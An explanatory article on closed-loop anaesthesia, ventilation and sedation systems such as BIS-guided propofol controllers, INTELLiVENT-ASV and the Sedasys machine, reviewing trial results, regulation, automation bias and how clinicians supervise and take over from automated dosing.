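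The anaesthesia and ventilation controllers in these trials mostly follow equations or rules that engineers wrote, so they may not count as AI under the AI Act.

### A loop for sleep and a loop for breathing

During general anaesthesia, a monitor can convert the brain's electrical activity into the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that falls as anaesthesia deepens. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60. Patients may move or remember the surgery if anaesthesia is too light, and may have unstable circulation or be confused after the operation if it is too deep.

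ICU Management & Practice (2016) describes a closed loop that aims for a bispectral index (BIS) of 50 and takes a reading every five seconds. If the surgeon makes a cut and the index rises to 62, the controller gives more of the anaesthetic propofol, then reduces the dose as the index falls. At 720 readings an hour, the anaesthetist can't check each response, but can watch the trend and notice things the index doesn't measure, such as bleeding. If muscle activity raised the index, the controller might deepen the anaesthesia of a patient whose blood pressure was already low.

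A ventilator loop can follow two measurements. A sensor on the skin estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and another in the breathing circuit measures carbon dioxide at the end of each breath. The clinician sets a target range for each. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* explains that INTELLiVENT-ASV, a commercial system, then adjusts four settings breath by breath. It controls oxygen through the oxygen content of the gas and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, and carbon dioxide through the size and number of breaths.

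Suppose a woman receives 14 breaths of 500 ml a minute, or 7 litres in all, and her carbon dioxide is 50 mmHg when it should be between 35 and 45. Carbon dioxide is roughly inversely proportional to ventilation, so to bring it down to 40 the ventilator has to deliver

$$7 \times \frac{50}{40} = 8.75 \text{ litres a minute}$$

That is 17 or 18 breaths of the same size. The system could also give larger breaths, and it uses a formula to find the combination of number and size that takes the least work.

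The right carbon dioxide target depends on the patient. *ACTiVE*, a review on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, lists 35 to 45 mmHg for most patients, 45 to 55 for people whose carbon dioxide is always high, and about 35 after a brain injury. With the wrong preset, the ventilator would accurately guide the patient towards a harmful level. Clinicians choose the preset and can override it at any time.

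The system can also test whether a patient is ready to breathe alone. It reduces its support to a minimum for about 30 minutes, and if the patient becomes unstable, it restores the earlier settings and logs the change. The clinician still decides when to remove the breathing tube.

### Better control, similar survival

The newest meta-analysis of anaesthesia loops covers 17 trials with 1,898 patients. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports that automation increased the time patients spent within 10 units of the BIS target by 17.6%. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised (BIS below 40) and no more time too lightly anaesthetised (BIS above 60). Clinicians could also remove the breathing tube sooner. The amount of propofol and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure did not differ.

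The size of the gain varies between trials. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, patients' BIS was between 40 and 60 for 84% of the time with a closed loop and 80% without one. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* tested a system that controls a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant together. Anaesthesia was adequate for 87% of the time with the system and 65% with anaesthetists. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial in 120 children aged 1 to 6, also found that patients spent more time at an adequate depth with a closed loop.

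A closed-loop system helps only with the variable it controls. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* describes a trial in burn surgery in which a controller dosed the painkiller remifentanil using a signal related to pain. The bispectral index (BIS), a measure of anaesthetic depth, was on target only 37% of the time with automation and 43% with standard care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, patients were too deeply anaesthetised more than half the time, although clinicians were there to correct it.

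Time in the BIS range also makes these controllers look good because engineers built them to keep BIS steady. There is less evidence about how patients fare afterwards. GlobalRPH's *Automated Anesthesia Systems*, a secondary account, reports that cognitive scores a week after surgery fell by a median of one point with manual control and stayed the same with a system of three controllers. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann searched the literature up to November 2022 for *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, and still called the technology a research tool with uncertain risks and benefits.

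Automated control of anaesthetic gases is more developed. Innolitics' *Et Control* summarises a 208-patient trial of a device that adjusts the gas supply until the patient's exhaled anaesthetic and oxygen reach the levels the anaesthetist has chosen. The device kept both within acceptable limits about as well as manual control did, and it reached new targets faster. Adverse events did not differ significantly between the two methods.

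*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, the best evidence on outcomes for ventilation. The trial randomly assigned patients at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland to automated ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a strict protocol, and the analysis included 1,201 of them. The main measure was the number of days patients spent alive and off the ventilator in the first 28. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

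The Bottom Line reports that 37.2% of patients died within 28 days with automation and 36.5% without. Severe lack of oxygen affected 16.0% of patients in the automated group and 21.1% in the other, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Automation improved the quality of ventilation, judged by whether the settings stayed in a safe zone, but the researchers had enough data to assess this in only 13% of patients.

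The comparison group received expert care from teams with an interest in ventilation, so automation might help more in a hospital with fewer specialists. Equal outcomes would also be a good result if the system saved staff work. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, cites earlier studies in which staff had to adjust the automated ventilator less often.

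Learned systems for dosing drugs in intensive care have so far been tested mainly as tools for advising doctors. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a doctor gives the dose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, checked another system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. A doctor supervising such a system would therefore have to overrule it mostly in the cases that are hardest to judge.

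### Sedasys and the price of having someone nearby

Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon, let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol without an anaesthetist in the room. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes a loop that acted mainly to reduce the dose. The team chose the dose rate, and the machine could lower it or stop the infusion if the patient's breathing or oxygen level deteriorated.

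The machine capped the initial maintenance rate at 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and enforced a three-minute wait between increases. It also checked that the patient was still responsive by using sound and vibration to prompt them to squeeze a handset. The patient's response determined how far the team could raise the dose.

When blood oxygen fell to 92%, a yellow alarm sounded and the machine paused the propofol, restarting it at a lower rate once the problem cleared. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, a red alarm sounded and the propofol stayed off until a clinician restarted it. A red alarm for low blood pressure did not change the dose, because the drug might not be the cause. This division of work was sensible because the machine acted by itself when less propofol was likely to help, and the clinician decided what to do when the cause was unclear.

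The team could also press a button to give an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, as much as the maximum initial rate would deliver in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The only firm limit was a 90-second wait between these doses. During an alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing, the machine displayed a warning against an extra dose but did not block it, so clinicians could override the loop and give more of the drug when doing so was dangerous. In the main trial, they used the button in 77% of colonoscopies.

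A trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedatives, given by a nurse by hand. In colonoscopies, Sedasys patients had much less oxygen loss, measured by depth and duration together, and recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes, compared with 6.3 for the other group. But 12 of 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 given the usual drugs. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The trial also can't separate the effect of the automation from that of the drug, because only the Sedasys group received propofol.

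The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the machine. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections, including too little safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions in 2009, but the agency initially refused to approve the machine. According to MIT Technology Review, the society dropped its opposition after Johnson & Johnson agreed to limit the machine to certain procedures.

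The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for relatively healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. One team member had to watch the patient and manage the sedation, and could not help with the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available.

FDA was prepared to drop that last condition if further studies went well. In one, researchers were to record how trained staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the condition in place. No confirmed failures among the roughly 840 patients expected to remain after dropouts would have meant, with 95% confidence, that staff failed to respond in at most about 0.4% of patients.

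The study ended after 51 patients, according to Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. Even if none of them had experienced a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both required studies as terminated, so they never showed that Sedasys users could manage without an anaesthetist nearby.

*Case study*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), dates the launch of Sedasys to October 2014 and its failure to March 2016, and attributes the failure to a lack of demand. Gapinski (2016) reports that Ethicon denied safety played a part. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But the provider could bill separately, whereas the hospital had to pay for Sedasys out of its fixed fee. One Seattle hospital had used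 the machine in more than 8,000 procedures and was sorry to lose it.

The staffing condition probably made the machine harder to sell. A clinic without an anaesthesia professional on site could not use it, and a hospital that had one gained less from a machine meant to replace that person. FDA's caution was still reasonable, because patients sometimes became unresponsive and nobody had shown that the new users could reliably rescue them.

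### Whether clinicians notice mistakes

Research on pilots and other operators gives reason to doubt that people can watch reliable machines for long. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies showing that nobody can sustain efficient attention for hours. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people miss more failures when the automation is more reliable. Even when it fails often, they detect its errors less well than when doing the task by hand. Boredom with a dependable machine may be only part of the reason, because *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was.

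Clinical simulations give a more mixed picture. *Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment* compared anaesthetists who were treating a simulated patient with others who only observed. Both groups recognised a crisis at similar vital signs, so watching did not make the observers noticeably slower. But many in both groups recognised it only after blood pressure had fallen dangerously low or the patient had deteriorated significantly. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* cites an earlier study in which anaesthetists stayed just as vigilant when machines or assistants kept their records. That is reassuring about automated record keeping, but anaesthetists whose records are automated still decide every dose, unlike those supervising a closed-loop system.

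Clinicians may also react more slowly than the controller they supervise. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, asked 20 anaesthetists to treat a simulated patient who lost 2 litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later the anaesthetists repeated the case, but a closed loop secretly gave the fluids and ignored their orders. The closed loop began treatment significantly earlier than the anaesthetists had. If the closed loop failed during a real bleed, the anaesthetist would have to notice both the bleeding and the failure.

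*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether doctors would stop a learned controller. In a simulated intensive care unit, 38 doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug to raise blood pressure. The researchers then showed them doses that supposedly came from an AI system and asked whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe doses.

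These results probably overstate how well doctors would do in practice. A third of the doses were unsafe, the errors were extreme, and nobody was in a hurry. If only one dose in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 290 safe doses and still have a 17% chance of missing the unsafe one. An intensive care unit could not work with so many interruptions, so its doctors would have to intervene less often and might then miss more errors.

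Automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, can be much stronger in other tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less.

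Sivaraman and colleagues found that doctors can do better than the AI advice they receive. They gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex sepsis decisions in which the AI was often wrong. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. The researchers think that weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. But the physicians still missed the best treatment in more than four in ten decisions, and they considered decisions one at a time rather than monitoring a machine that makes hundreds.

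### Helping clinicians take over

Clinicians can reduce automation bias by making their own assessment before they see the machine's. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this, along with training on deliberately wrong AI advice. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' experiment had already chosen a dose, which may partly explain why they rejected so many unsafe ones. A closed loop that changes the dose every few seconds leaves no time to assess each change first, but an anaesthetist could predict the dose for the next half hour and investigate if the controller's differed widely.

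The display should also show what the controller is about to do. Automation-induced complacency is more likely when a system does not explain its behaviour, but an explanation helps only if clinicians use it. Eye-tracking in Festor and colleagues' study showed that doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations or look back at the patient's monitor or chart to investigate.

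A better display might put the planned dose next to the measurement most likely to show that the dose is wrong. An anaesthesia screen could show the propofol planned for the next few minutes beside the blood pressure, so the anaesthetist would see at once if the controller was about to give more to a patient whose pressure was falling. The plan should also be specific. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time.

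Graded alarms can give clinicians more time. At a yellow alarm, Sedasys reduced the drug before the patient was in serious trouble, so the patient was already receiving less when the team assessed them. Grading also keeps the most urgent alarm rare. In the Sedasys trial, 35% of colonoscopy patients stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds at least once, about the same as with manual sedation. If every such pause set off the loudest alarm, staff would hear it in about a third of colonoscopies and might start responding more slowly.

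Clinicians also need to keep practising manual control. APSF's *“Vigilance” Discussed by ASA Panel* reports that a panel proposed giving them regular manual tasks, real or simulated. An anaesthetist could run one case in ten by hand, but those patients would probably spend less time at the right depth of anaesthesia. Simulation avoids this problem and can include failures too dangerous to stage with a real patient.

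### Using these lessons where nobody is watching

Some hospital safeguards would be dangerous at home. When Et Control detects an error, it returns to manual gas flow, which is safe only because an anaesthetist is there to adjust the flow.

Stopping the drug until someone restarts it also works better in a sedation room than in a bedroom. When Sedasys cut off the propofol, the patient soon woke up, and the nurse could restart the drug if the alarm was false. After a false blockage alarm on a Tandem Mobi pump, insulin delivery also stayed off until someone restarted it, but the user might be asleep.

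Clinicians can also replace a controller that doesn't suit the patient. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* reports that one automated ventilation mode, PAV+, had to be stopped in a large proportion of patients. Intensive care staff can switch to another mode within moments, whereas someone with an unsuitable implant may have to wait for an appointment or an operation.

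Dose limits and automatic reductions work as well without a clinician if too little treatment is not dangerous. Manufacturers of home devices could also follow FDA's plan for Sedasys by setting an acceptable rate of missed alarms before they test their users. A parent at 3 a.m. is unlikely to do better than the intensive care doctors, who were awake and had come to assess the patient.
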